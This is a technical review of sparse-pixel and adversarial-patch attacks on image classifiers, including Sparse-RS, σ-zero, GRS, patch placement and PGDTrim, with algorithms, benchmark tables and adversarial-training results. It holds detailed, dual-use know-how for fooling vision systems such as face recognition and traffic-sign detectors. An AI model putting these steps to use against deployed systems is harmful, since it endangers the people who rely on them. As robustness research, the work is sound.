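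Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. With a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, it swaps seven or eight at first, four after 50 queries, and one from query 4,000 onwards. Large swaps make fast progress while the chosen set of pixels is still poor, but later they would undo more progress than they make.

This simple procedure beat the gradient attacks of its time. In Croce and colleagues' tests on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, changing 50 pixels with Sparse-RS gave an error rate of 95.8%, while PGD0 reached only 81.2% even with full access to the model. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image, after a median of 25 queries. It needs no projection step because every swap leaves exactly *k* pixels changed. After each swap, it also tests how the model actually responds to the full colour change. These properties also make it easy to adapt to patches.

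### σ-zero: a smooth count

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS work with a fixed *k*. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for the smallest number of changes that fools the model. The L0 norm adds 1 for every changed value however small the change, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. σ-zero uses a smooth stand-in, in which a value that changes by *v* adds

*v*² / (*v*² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

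A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the count, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The slope is steepest at a change of about 0.02 and more than 1,000 times shallower at 0.5. Gradient descent on this count therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones, whereas the L1 norm pushes both with equal strength.

The attack minimises the sum of two terms. The first is this count divided by the number of values in the image, and the second is a loss that is at least 1 while the model is right and zero once it errs. While the model is right, the loss dominates and the attack searches for changes that cause an error. Once the model errs, only the count is left, so the attack tries to remove unnecessary changes.

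The smooth count alone would leave small changes all over the image, so after each step σ-zero sets to zero every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises a little when the image fools the model and falls when it doesn't, by amounts that shrink with the step size. The attack keeps the sparsest successful result it has found. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, it needed a median of 5 changed values and 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competitor needed 7 values and almost four minutes.

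Cinà and colleagues also tested σ-zero at fixed budgets, with 1,000 steps for the gradient attacks and 2,000 queries for Sparse-RS. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports much weaker results for σ-zero at 10,000 steps. On nine defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with a limit of 20 pixels, σ-zero left between 19% and 37% of images correctly classified, while the best attacks left between 3% and 12%. Much of the discrepancy probably arises because σ-zero counts changed colour values, while the limit applies to pixels. σ-zero gains nothing by placing three changes in the same pixel, so it can exceed a 20-pixel limit by changing only 21 values.

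### Why the standard test needs three attacks

Zhong and Liu combined their two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which became the usual test of robustness under a pixel budget. It runs the unprojected version, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. An image counts as broken if any of the three makes the model misclassify it, and each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break.

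None of the three attacks could measure robustness reliably on its own. On an ImageNet vision transformer (XCiT) with 50 changed pixels, the better version of Sparse-PGD left 30.5% of images correctly classified, and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD, with 20 changed pixels, Sparse-PGD left 80.5% correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 61.4%. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with only gradient-based attacks would therefore have overestimated its robustness by about 19 percentage points.

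### Proposals and acceptance

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains these failures by describing every such attack as a local search. The current state is a set of *k* pixels with their colours. The attack proposes a new state, then uses a rule to decide whether to move there.

| Attack | How it proposes a change | When it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | gradient step on scores and colours | always |
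| Sparse-RS | random pixels, random corner colours | only if the loss improves |
| GRS | random pixels weighted by the gradient, colours from its sign | only if the loss improves |

Sparse-PGD follows the gradient even when it is misleading. Sparse-RS avoids this problem because it doesn't use the gradient, but it wastes queries where the gradient would have helped. The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes and the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS to decide which to keep.

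A toy example shows how much the acceptance rule matters when the gradient is useless. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20. The model makes an error if at least 10 of those 20 are helpful. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which other pixels are changed.

An attacker who accepts every blind proposal is in effect drawing a new random set at each step. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 of the 20 pixels, and the chance that a given 10 are all helpful is at most (50/1024)¹⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying the two shows that the chance of success at each step is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 70 million. For truly random sets, the exact chance is closer to one in 250 million.

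An attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs far fewer steps, because they never have to draw ten helpful pixels at once. When the set contains *j* helpful pixels, a swap improves it if it removes an unhelpful pixel, with probability (20 − *j*)/20, and adds a helpful one, with probability (50 − *j*)/1004. The first improvement takes 20.1 steps on average, the tenth takes 44.5, and all ten together take about 300. Croce and colleagues had derived the same kind of sum for Sparse-RS on a linear model.

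Real models are nearly additive for small changes. The effect of swapping one pixel for another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and dropping the other. The assumption that the gradient is useless to the attacker is more extreme and has to be tested on each model.

### What the gradient is good for

For that measurement, the researchers ran a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models and paused it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they tried single additions and single removals on the real model and compared the results with the gradient's predictions. They drew five rules from these comparisons.

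**An attack should accept a move only if the true loss improves.** The predicted size of a change is a poor guide to its real size. Before step 1,000, the correlation between the two was between 0.10 and 0.28 on the nine RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet. Checking the loss takes one run of the model, which the attack needs anyway.

**GRS follows the gradient loosely when adding pixels.** It draws candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's predicted gain exceeds the average and *T* is a temperature. At *T* = 4, a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At *T* = 1, it is 55 times as likely. GRS needs this randomness because the predictions can be wrong for the highest-ranked pixels. On one defended ImageNet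 model, changing each of the top 0.1% of pixels was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. The pixels with the steepest slopes were also those whose slopes changed fastest.

A loose draw also limits the damage from a bad gradient. If the predictions followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the true gains, a draw at *T* = 4 would find improvements at least 97% as often as a blind draw. At *T* = 1, this guarantee would fall to 61%. Real predictions have more extreme values than a bell curve, which weakens the guarantee. On three defended ImageNet networks, a draw at *T* = 2 or below would effectively choose among one to three of the 50,126 candidates.

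**An attack should follow the predicted ranking more closely when removing pixels than when adding them.** On the four defended ImageNet models, the predicted ranking of pixels to remove had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true ranking, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add. GRS therefore uses *T* = 1 for removals. On CIFAR-10, the removal ranking was reliable on some models and poor on others. Its correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.36 on the five models where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-PGD lost.

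GRS chooses a pixel's colour from the signs of the gradient. This needs only three signs at one pixel, while choosing which pixel to change requires ranking thousands correctly. If the slope for red is negative, more red lowers the margin, so GRS sets red to 1; otherwise it sets red to 0. It does the same for green and blue. This method picked the best of the eight corner colours 26% to 36% of the time on the RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Adjusting the colours further did not help.

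GRS avoids proposing the same pixel twice before a move succeeds. The gradient stays the same until the attack moves, so GRS would otherwise keep drawing the same few pixels. It keeps a list of the pixels it has tried and clears the list after each accepted move, or when too few untried pixels remain.

### The algorithm

GRS begins with *k* random pixels in random colours and repeats these steps until the model errs or the steps run out:

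1. Compute the predicted gain of every unused pixel at its best corner colour, and the predicted contribution of every pixel in use.
2. Draw some unused pixels at *T* = 4 and equally many used ones at *T* = 1, leaving out those on the list. As in Sparse-RS, the number shrinks over the run.
3. Swap them, and give each new pixel its corner colour.
4. Run the model and compute the new gradient. If the margin has fallen, keep the new state and clear the list. Otherwise return to the old state.

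For example, an unused pixel might have colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with margin slopes of −1, 0.4 and 0.1 for red, green and blue. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.2 and 0.09. The predicted gain is 1.09, and the new colour is pure red. Only step 4 can determine whether the pixel really helps.

### Results against the three-attack test

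The main comparison has 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. The researchers tuned GRS on separate images, gave every main attack 10,000 steps or queries, and compared the attacks image by image with a paired significance test. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 settings. It was significantly stronger in 8, significantly weaker in 1, and not significantly different in the other 9. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

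| Model | *k* | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
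| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

On the undefended ResNet-50, changing 50 of 50,176 pixels left 3.3% of images correctly classified. Sparse-AutoAttack left slightly fewer, but the difference was not significant in this run. It was significant in one of three runs with different random starts, and again when the budget rose to 100 pixels.

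GRS also needs less compute. If a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two runs of the model, a step of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three runs and a query of Sparse-RS takes one. At 10,000 steps per attack, GRS takes 30,000 runs per image and sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 70,000. Only images that survive to the end need all 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all three other attacks on every image took 527 to 699 seconds.

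GRS and sparse-AutoAttack succeed on partly different images. Across all CIFAR-10 settings, GRS succeeded on 455 images where sparse-AutoAttack failed, and sparse-AutoAttack succeeded on 263 where GRS failed. Running both on XCiT reduces the share of correctly classified images to 23.4%, three percentage points lower than with GRS alone.

### How much greedy acceptance contributes

The researchers removed the rules one at a time to see which mattered. Accepting every proposal weakened the attack by far the most. It left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more images correctly classified on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 to 24.0 points more on ImageNet with 50 pixels. On the undefended ResNet-50, the share of correctly classified images rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. Sparse-RS, which ignores the gradient but tests every swap, left 5.3% correctly classified on the same model.

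The other rules contribute less. On CIFAR-10, the attack lost 0.9 to 2.5 points when it chose corner colours at random and 0.5 to 1.3 when it drew pixels without regard to the gradient. Without the list of tried pixels, it lost 4.0 points on the network trained against Sparse-PGD, 1.1 to 2.0 on three defended ImageNet models, and almost nothing elsewhere. An attack can still succeed without rejecting bad steps. Sparse-PGD accepts all of its steps and left the ResNet-50 with only 3.7% accuracy, probably because its scores change gradually and it restarts when it stalls. GRS has neither feature, so only its acceptance rule keeps it from drifting.

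The theory behind GRS covers only single steps. The researchers did not estimate λ, and common networks are smooth only in pieces, so the error limit helps explain the measurements but could not have predicted them. The theory also does not explain the results on the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD. On those networks, the gradient ranked pixels worse than chance and its colours were no better than guesses, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one and matched it on the other.

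Tuning may also have slightly inflated the ImageNet results. The researchers picked three settings, including the temperature for removals, from nine variants tried on two ImageNet models. On new images, the chosen settings gained 2.3 and 2.8 points on those two models and 0.9 to 1.6 points on the other three. GRS also needs gradients, so an attacker who can only query a model, as with a purchased camera system that returns scores, has to use Sparse-RS or a surrogate model.

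## How much the position of a single patch matters

A single patch has far fewer possible positions than a set of scattered pixels, so researchers can test a finished patch at every position and map where it works.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, made such maps and released them as a benchmark called PatchMap. They took ten ready-made patches and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel, across and down, in three sizes. At each position they recorded the label and confidence that an undefended ResNet-50 returned. They counted a success whenever the label changed, on images the model had first classified correctly. For two of the ten patches, they report the share of images on which at least one position worked:

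| Patch size | Share of the image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The paper gives the area of the smallest patch as 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

At a random position, the 50 × 50 "Plate" patch fooled the same model on only 39% of images. Kimhi and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no access to the attacked model. A separate segmentation network marks which pixels belong to objects, and the attacker places the patch where it covers the most object pixels. This raised the success rate to 46%, so knowing where the object is gave the attacker only 7 of the 45 percentage points between a random position and the best one. Across four undefended classifiers, the rule raised this patch's success rate by an average of 6.5 points, slightly less than the 8 points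 given in the paper's summary.

Which patch is better depends on whether the attacker controls the position. The "Guitar" patch beats the "Plate" patch when each is in its best position, but at random positions "Guitar" fools the model on only 32% of images, compared with 39% for "Plate".

The maps are less complete than the word "exhaustive" in the paper suggests. The full grid would take about 19 billion runs of the model, and Kimhi and colleagues made about 110 million. Excluding placements that extend past the frame saves only about a fifth of the runs, so the maps must cover a small sample of the possible image-patch pairs. The best-position figures also come from thousands of attempts per image, so if the correct label leads by a narrow margin, the model may change its answer at one of those positions whatever the patch contains.

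### How much of the effect is occlusion

A patch can cause an error just by hiding part of the object. Pasting blank squares of the same size at the same positions and counting the errors would measure this effect, but PatchMap has no such control. Its segmentation rule even relies on occlusion, since Kimhi and colleagues reasoned that covering an object's pixels should hurt a classifier without further optimisation.

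The closest thing to a control is in *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers attacks on four models that match infrared images to text. Li and colleagues put a 37 × 37 patch at the edge of each image and compared their optimised pattern with patterns from three earlier infrared attacks at the same position. The earlier patterns lowered accuracy by at most 15.6 percentage points, while theirs lowered it by 35.9 to 98.0 points, depending on the model. Position and lost image content cannot explain that difference. However, the earlier patterns were not blank, and Li and colleagues do not report how much a plain grey square would lower accuracy.

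Attacks that leave the object visible also show that occlusion is not necessary. LaVAN, a patch attack that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg published in 2018, fooled classifiers with a small patch on the background. Croce and colleagues changed a border two pixels wide and fooled ResNet-50 on 94.0% of images and VGG-16 on 90.2%. Targeted attacks are further evidence, because hiding an object would not by itself make the model output the attacker's label. Croce and colleagues' 40 × 40 patches, each made for a single image, caused ResNet-50 to output a randomly chosen target label 55.6% of the time.

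However, a patch can succeed without optimised content. In *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested an attack that moves an ordinary sticker around a face without changing the sticker's pattern. It fooled three face recognition models on 35% to 49% of images. Fawzi and Frossard had earlier attacked classifiers with single-colour rectangles, choosing only their shape and position. Optimised content clearly adds a great deal, but it remains unclear how much of PatchMap's 69% to 71% for tiny patches comes from their patterns.

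### Why position has no direct gradient

As with scattered pixels, the gradient is a poor guide to large changes, and moving a patch even one pixel can change the image a lot. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, each pixel inside it takes the value of its left neighbour, a column of the original image reappears on the left, and another column is covered on the right. For a 50 × 50 patch, this affects up to 2,550 pixels. Adversarial patterns are often noisy, so some of those pixels may change by the full range of values. The position is also a pair of whole numbers, so there are no allowed values in between over which to measure a slope.

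A finished patch works best near the position where it was optimised, which limits what an attacker can gain by moving it afterwards. Wei and colleagues studied this on 1,000 face images. A patch that they optimised beside an eye came to look like a distorted eye, and one on an eyebrow came to look like an eyebrow. When they moved finished patches to every allowed position on the face, the patches still worked only close to their original positions. The model's confidence in the attacker's chosen identity fell as the patch moved away.

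### Trying neighbouring positions

The most direct solution is to move the patch a little after each change to its content. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, start with random content at a random position and repeat these steps:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's values.
2. Shift every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the valid range.
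3. Move the patch, with its content, two pixels up, down, left and right, and run the model on each version.
4. Keep the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises it, leave the patch where it is.

Another version tries one random direction per step. It takes twice as many forward runs of the model as optimising content alone, compared with five times as many for the four-direction version.

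Rao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB, using 32 × 32 pixel images from both. The patch measured 8 × 8 pixels and could not touch the central 10 × 10 pixels, which they assumed to hold the essential features. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, position made no difference, since every version of the attack raised the error rate to at least 99.9%. Position mattered much more on the traffic signs, where the error rate was 12.5% with a patch fixed near the top left corner, 95.4% with a randomly placed patch, and 98.8% with one that moved in the best of four directions.

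Moving the patch gained little partly because of how the attacks were tested. Every attack had 33 attempts per image and needed only one success, so the "random" attack was already searching over up to 33 positions. Moving the patch helped more when attacks had only three attempts of 50 steps each. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly placed patches, the error rate was 16.8% without movement and 26.3% when the attack tried one random direction per step. Using the extra forward runs for 50 more content steps instead raised the error rate only to 18.1%.

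### Training against patches that move

Rao and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training, in which a model learns from both clean and attacked images. Half the images in each training batch were clean, and the other half carried patches computed against the current model. The table gives error rates under the four-direction attack. In the equal-compute columns, each training attack used 50 forward passes per image.

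| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, equal cost | Traffic signs | Traffic signs, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | – | 98.8% | – |
| Random content, random position | 99.9% | – | 79.9% | – |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 85.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| Adversarial, random position | 63.3% | 35.7% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial, one direction tried | 62.8% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
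| Adversarial, four directions tried | 45.1% | 56.5% | 10.6% | 23.2% |

Testing at only one patch position can be misleading. The traffic sign model trained on patches in a fixed corner had an error rate of 3.0% when the attacker used the same corner and 93.9% when the patch could move. Training with patches at random positions removed most of this weakness.

It is less clear whether moving patches during training is worthwhile. With equal compute, random placement gave by far the best result on CIFAR-10, and it also beat four-direction training, which used more compute. Random placement used 50 content steps per image and four-direction training only ten, so stronger patch content probably mattered more than better positions. On traffic signs, trying one direction worked best. None of this training noticeably harmed accuracy on clean images. With four directions, the clean error rate fell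 from 9.7% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 2.7% on traffic signs.

### Random search

An attacker who sees only a model's output scores can randomly change the patch's position as well as its contents. Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, starts by covering the patch with random coloured squares. It then tries either adding a new coloured square inside the patch or moving the whole patch, and keeps the change if the loss improves. In untargeted attacks, every fifth attempt is a move. The patch can initially move by up to 75% of the image's width or height, and this range shrinks steadily to zero.

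With a 20 × 20 patch, Patch-RS fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%. It needed a median of 429 queries on VGG-16 and 438 on ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues also ran the attack by Rao and colleagues with full access to the gradients, and it succeeded on 98.3% of images for VGG-16 and 82.2% for ResNet-50. When they replaced the true gradients with estimates from queries, its success rate fell to 55.1% on VGG-16 and 40.6% on ResNet-50.

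Croce and colleagues varied how the queries were divided between position and content. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time with nine moves for every change of content, 79.6% with equal numbers of each, and 78.4% with one move for every nine changes. VGG-16 showed a similar pattern. A search can thus find a good enough position with a small part of its queries, but its success rate falls more when few queries go to the content.

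Random search can get stuck at a position where every proposed move makes the loss worse. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li) uses simulated annealing to escape. If a move worsens the loss by *d*, the attack accepts it with probability exp(−*d*·*k*/*t*), where *k* is the number of queries so far and *t* is a constant. If *t* is 100, the attack accepts a move that worsens the loss by 0.1 90% of the time at query 100, 37% of the time at query 1,000, and almost never at query 10,000. CamoPatch builds the patch from semi-transparent circles. Once the patch fools the model, the search favours positions and colours that keep the patch similar to the image underneath.

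### Learning where to put the patch

Wei and colleagues choose position and content together using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a numerical reward. They attacked face recognition systems with a patch of 25 × 30 pixels that could not cover the eyes, nose or other facial features. The attacker can query the target system for scores and has full access to several surrogate models. For each new face, the attack starts with an untrained network and proceeds as follows:

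1. The network takes the face image and assigns a probability to each allowed position. It also proposes how much weight to give each surrogate and how large the gradient steps should be.
2. The attack draws five combinations of these choices.
3. For each combination, it fills the patch at the chosen position by running 150 gradient steps on the surrogates.
4. It queries the target system once with each result. In an untargeted attack, the reward is one minus the score for the person's true identity.
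5. It adjusts the network so that choices with high rewards become more likely, and repeats until the attack succeeds or 50 rounds have passed.

The comparison below covers untargeted attacks on FaceNet, one of the target systems. The method that moves a fixed sticker is *Adversarial Sticker*, an earlier attack by three of the same researchers. It uses a form of differential evolution, which combines candidate positions to propose new ones and keeps those that work better.

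| What the attack searches | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a fixed sticker | 48.8% | 408 |
| Content at a fixed position | 65.8% | 1,972 |
| Position and content in turn, adapted from Rao and colleagues | 76.8% | 1,105 |
| Position and ready-made textures (PatchAttack) | 94.5% | 1,204 |
| Position and content together | 96.7% | 11 |

The small number of queries is somewhat misleading. Each query follows 150 gradient steps on three surrogates, so 11 queries imply nearly 5,000 gradient computations on other models. The attack that searched position and content in turn had to estimate its gradients from queries. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a joint search from the benefit of surrogates. The advantage in success rate also varies. On another system, CosFace50, the joint attack succeeded on 62.5% of images and PatchAttack on 61.4%. Still,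 moving most of the computation to surrogates helps an attacker who pays for each query or risks detection.

### Making the position continuous

An attacker with access to gradients can also give the patch fractional coordinates. Suppose the patch lies a fraction *t* of a pixel to the left of a whole-number position. An image pixel then takes the value (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*·*b*, where *a* and *b* are the two neighbouring patch values that overlap it. This is a differentiable warp, and the pixel's value has a slope of *b* − *a* with respect to *t*. To get the slope of the loss with respect to the patch's position, the attacker multiplies each affected pixel's slope by the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel, then adds up the results. The attacker can then update position and content in the same gradient step.

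The slope still describes only the effect of a very small move. It can't show whether there is a better position on the other side of the image, so the search needs several starting points. Blending neighbouring pixels also alters the pattern. A checkerboard of black and white pixels turns uniformly grey when it shifts by half a pixel, so the loss may change because of the blur rather than the new position. Li and Ji's Generative Dynamic Patch Attack also uses continuous positions, and trains a network to output both a position and a pattern. Wei and colleagues object that continuous coordinates are poorly suited to a face when the allowed areas are separate regions.

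### Choosing the place first

Some attacks avoid the joint search by using a test that takes little compute to fix the position before they optimise the content. In InfraQR, Li and colleagues slide a plain grey square through 16 positions along the edges of the image. They pick the position where the square most reduces the match between the image and its correct label, then run up to 1,000 gradient steps on the pattern. On one model, this reduced accuracy from 98.67% to 0.70%. The method assumes that an optimised patch works best where a blank square does the most harm. Li and colleagues did not test this assumption, because their ablations varied the patch size and the optimisation settings but not the position.

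In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) look for a position where the patch will both work and escape notice. They compute an attention map with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which image regions support a given label. They divide each value in the map by an estimate of how easily a person would notice a change there. This estimate is low where colours vary both horizontally and vertically, as in foliage, and higher on smooth surfaces and on straight horizontal or vertical edges. They then add up the results inside each patch-sized window and choose the window with the largest total.

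With patches of 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image, IAP made four classifiers return "toaster" on 99.1% to 99.6% of images. The position probably contributed little to this result, because the conspicuous patch by Brown and colleagues reached 97.9% to 100% at the same size. The difference in visibility was clearer. In a study, 28 participants identified the IAP image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for images from a version of PGD confined to a patch. Dutta and Zhang did not separate the effects of position and their colour rules in this study.

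### What the searches cost

The attacks count different things, so their costs do not reduce to a single ranking.

| Method | Access to the attacked model | Cost of finding the position |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every position of a finished 50 × 50 patch | Outputs | 30,625 runs |
| Segmentation rule of Kimhi and colleagues | None | One run of a segmentation network |
| Neighbouring positions, Rao and colleagues | Gradients | One or four extra runs per content step |
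| Patch-RS | Scores | A fifth of all queries, or up to 2,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Wei and colleagues | Scores, plus surrogates | Part of the joint search: 11 to 27 queries in total on three systems |
| InfraQR | Scores and gradients | 16 runs |
| IAP | Gradients | One attention map, then a sum for each window |

IAP takes about 19 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, and Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the overhead to finding the position. An attacker could avoid this overhead by testing fewer windows, as they suggest, or by keeping running totals, since neighbouring windows share nearly all their pixels.

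The effort of finding a position rarely prevents an attack with a single patch. Sixteen runs, or a fifth of a query budget, are often enough to find a good position, although none of these methods guarantees the best one. With several patches, the number of possible combinations of positions multiplies, and the effect of each patch's position depends on where the others are.

### One position or any position

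All of these searches rely on the attacker being able to place the patch exactly at the position they find. An attacker without that control needs patch content that works on average over many positions. For a given image and patch size, the best result at one chosen position is always at least as good as the best average over positions, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. The practical question is how much the attacker loses by not controlling the position.

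Wei and colleagues tested how well a patch made for one position works when it is placed slightly off target. A shift of two pixels had almost no effect. A shift of five pixels, about a fifth of the width of the 25-to-30-pixel patch, reduced the attack's success rate from 96.7% to 79.2% on FaceNet and from 72.1% to 53.1% on another system, ArcFace50.

Croce and colleagues make their universal patches by placing them at random positions on 30 training images at a time, drawing new images and positions every 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, the resulting 50 × 50 patches produced the chosen label on 30.4% of new images, compared with 55.6% for the 40 × 40 patches made for individual images. Part of this gap comes from the new images, so the effect of losing control over position alone is smaller than the gap suggests. The target label mattered even more. The success rate was 92.5% for "digital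 clock" patches and 0% for "colobus" (a monkey) patches.

Dutta and Zhang trained each printed patch at four positions that their method had proposed for different models, and the patches fooled a classifier in 70% of test photographs. This is only a rough estimate, because the test used five photographs for each of five kinds of object.

In a real scene, the attacker chooses where to put the patch on an object, and the camera's viewpoint determines where it appears in the image. To reflect this, Wei and colleagues confined a 30 × 15 patch to the area of a traffic sign. In digital images, it made an object detector misread the sign 68.6% of the time, after an average of 36 queries. A patch for a moving camera needs both a well-chosen place on the object and content that works across many views, which expectation over transformation is designed to produce.

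## Optimising several patches at once

An attacker with one patch can try every position. At a thousand images per second, testing a finished 4 × 4 patch at all 48,841 positions in a 224 × 224 image takes 49 seconds. Two such patches have 1.2 billion layouts, which would take two weeks to test, and three patches would take about 600 years. Every further patch, up to the fourteenth, multiplies the number of layouts by at least 3,000.

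These times apply only if the attacker already has the patches' contents, but the best contents depend on the layout. Two patches may exploit the same weakness, so the second adds little, or they may succeed only together.

Nemcovsky and colleagues sort earlier patch attacks by the part of the problem they leave out. Some optimise contents at fixed positions, some move finished patches around, and some handle only a single patch. Their own attack, PGDTrim, first lets every pixel change, then removes pixels in stages until *k* remain, improving the colours between stages. This avoids a direct search through layouts.

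### Trimming a dense perturbation

For free pixels, PGDTrim works as follows:

1. Mark every pixel as changeable and start from a random perturbation.
2. Run 100 steps of PGD on the marked pixels. At each step, switch off a random part of the perturbation before computing the gradient.
3. Draw 1,000 random masks, each of which keeps only as many marked pixels as the next stage allows. Run the model once with each mask and record the loss.
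4. Give each pixel a score, which is the average loss over the masks that kept it.
5. Keep the pixels with the highest scores and return the rest to their original colours.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until *k* pixels remain, then run 100 more PGD steps with nothing switched off.

In symbols, the score of pixel *i* is

*s*ᵢ = average of L(θ, x + B ⊙ δ, y) over random masks B with Bᵢ = 1.

The score estimates how well the attack would do if it kept pixel *i* and a random selection of the others. Ideally, the attacker would find new colours for every mask before measuring its loss, because the colours in δ suit a larger set of pixels. That would take 100,000 gradient steps for each cut. PGDTrim uses the existing colours instead, so each mask needs only one run of the model.

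This shortcut works only if the perturbation still has some effect after losing many of its pixels. The random switching in step 2, known as dropout, makes this more likely. If the next cut will keep half the pixels, each pixel stays on with probability one half, so PGD optimises the colours to raise the loss even when about half the pixels are missing.

The way PGDTrim selects a perturbation works against this aim. After each PGD step, it measures the loss with the whole perturbation switched on, and it keeps the version with the highest loss. It would therefore discard a version that is slightly weaker as a whole but survives trimming better.

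### The schedule for 224 pixels

PGDTrim makes its cuts at powers of two. With a budget of 224 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the number of marked pixels falls like this:

50,176 → 32,768 → 16,384 → 8,192 → 4,096 → 2,048 → 1,024 → 512 → 256 → 224

The first of the nine cuts keeps 65% of the pixels, the next seven each keep half of what remains, and the last keeps 87.5%. The dropout before each cut uses the same proportions. The largest possible number of cuts is ⌈log₂ N⌉ − ⌊log₂ *k*⌋, where N is the number of pixels in the image. Here that is 16 − 7 = 9.

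Nemcovsky and colleagues report using 11 cuts in all their experiments. At this image size, the formula gives 11 cuts for *k* = 32 but only 9 for *k* = 224. They also restart the attack 11 times with fewer cuts, so that pixels removed by an intermediate cut can be selected again.

Counted the same way as for GRS, each PGD step takes four runs of the model, three for the gradient and one to check the loss. One cut takes about 1,400 runs, including the 1,000 for scoring. A single pass at *k* = 224 takes about 13,000 runs per image, not counting restarts.

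### Testing the scores on four pixels

The scoring rule assumes that a pixel that does well on average across different sets will also do well in the final set. A made-up example with four pixels, of which the attacker may keep two, shows when this holds. There are only six possible pairs, so random sampling is unnecessary. In the first version, the pixels add 4, 3, 1 and 0 to the loss, whatever else is present. In the second, pixels 1 and 2 still add 4 and 3, but pixels 3 and 4 add nothing unless both are present, in which case they together add 7.5.

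| Pair kept | Loss if contributions add | Loss if pixels 3 and 4 need each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 7.5 |

In the additive version, pixel 1 is in the pairs with losses 7, 5 and 4, so its score is 5.33. The other scores are 4.67, 3.33 and 2.67. PGDTrim keeps pixels 1 and 2, the best pair.

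In the second version, the scores are 5.00, 4.33, 4.83 and 4.83. PGDTrim keeps pixel 1 and either pixel 3 or pixel 4, for a loss of 4. The best pair gives a loss of 7.5, and the second best gives 7. The high loss of pixels 3 and 4 together raises both their scores, but the rule keeps only one of them, which is useless without the other.

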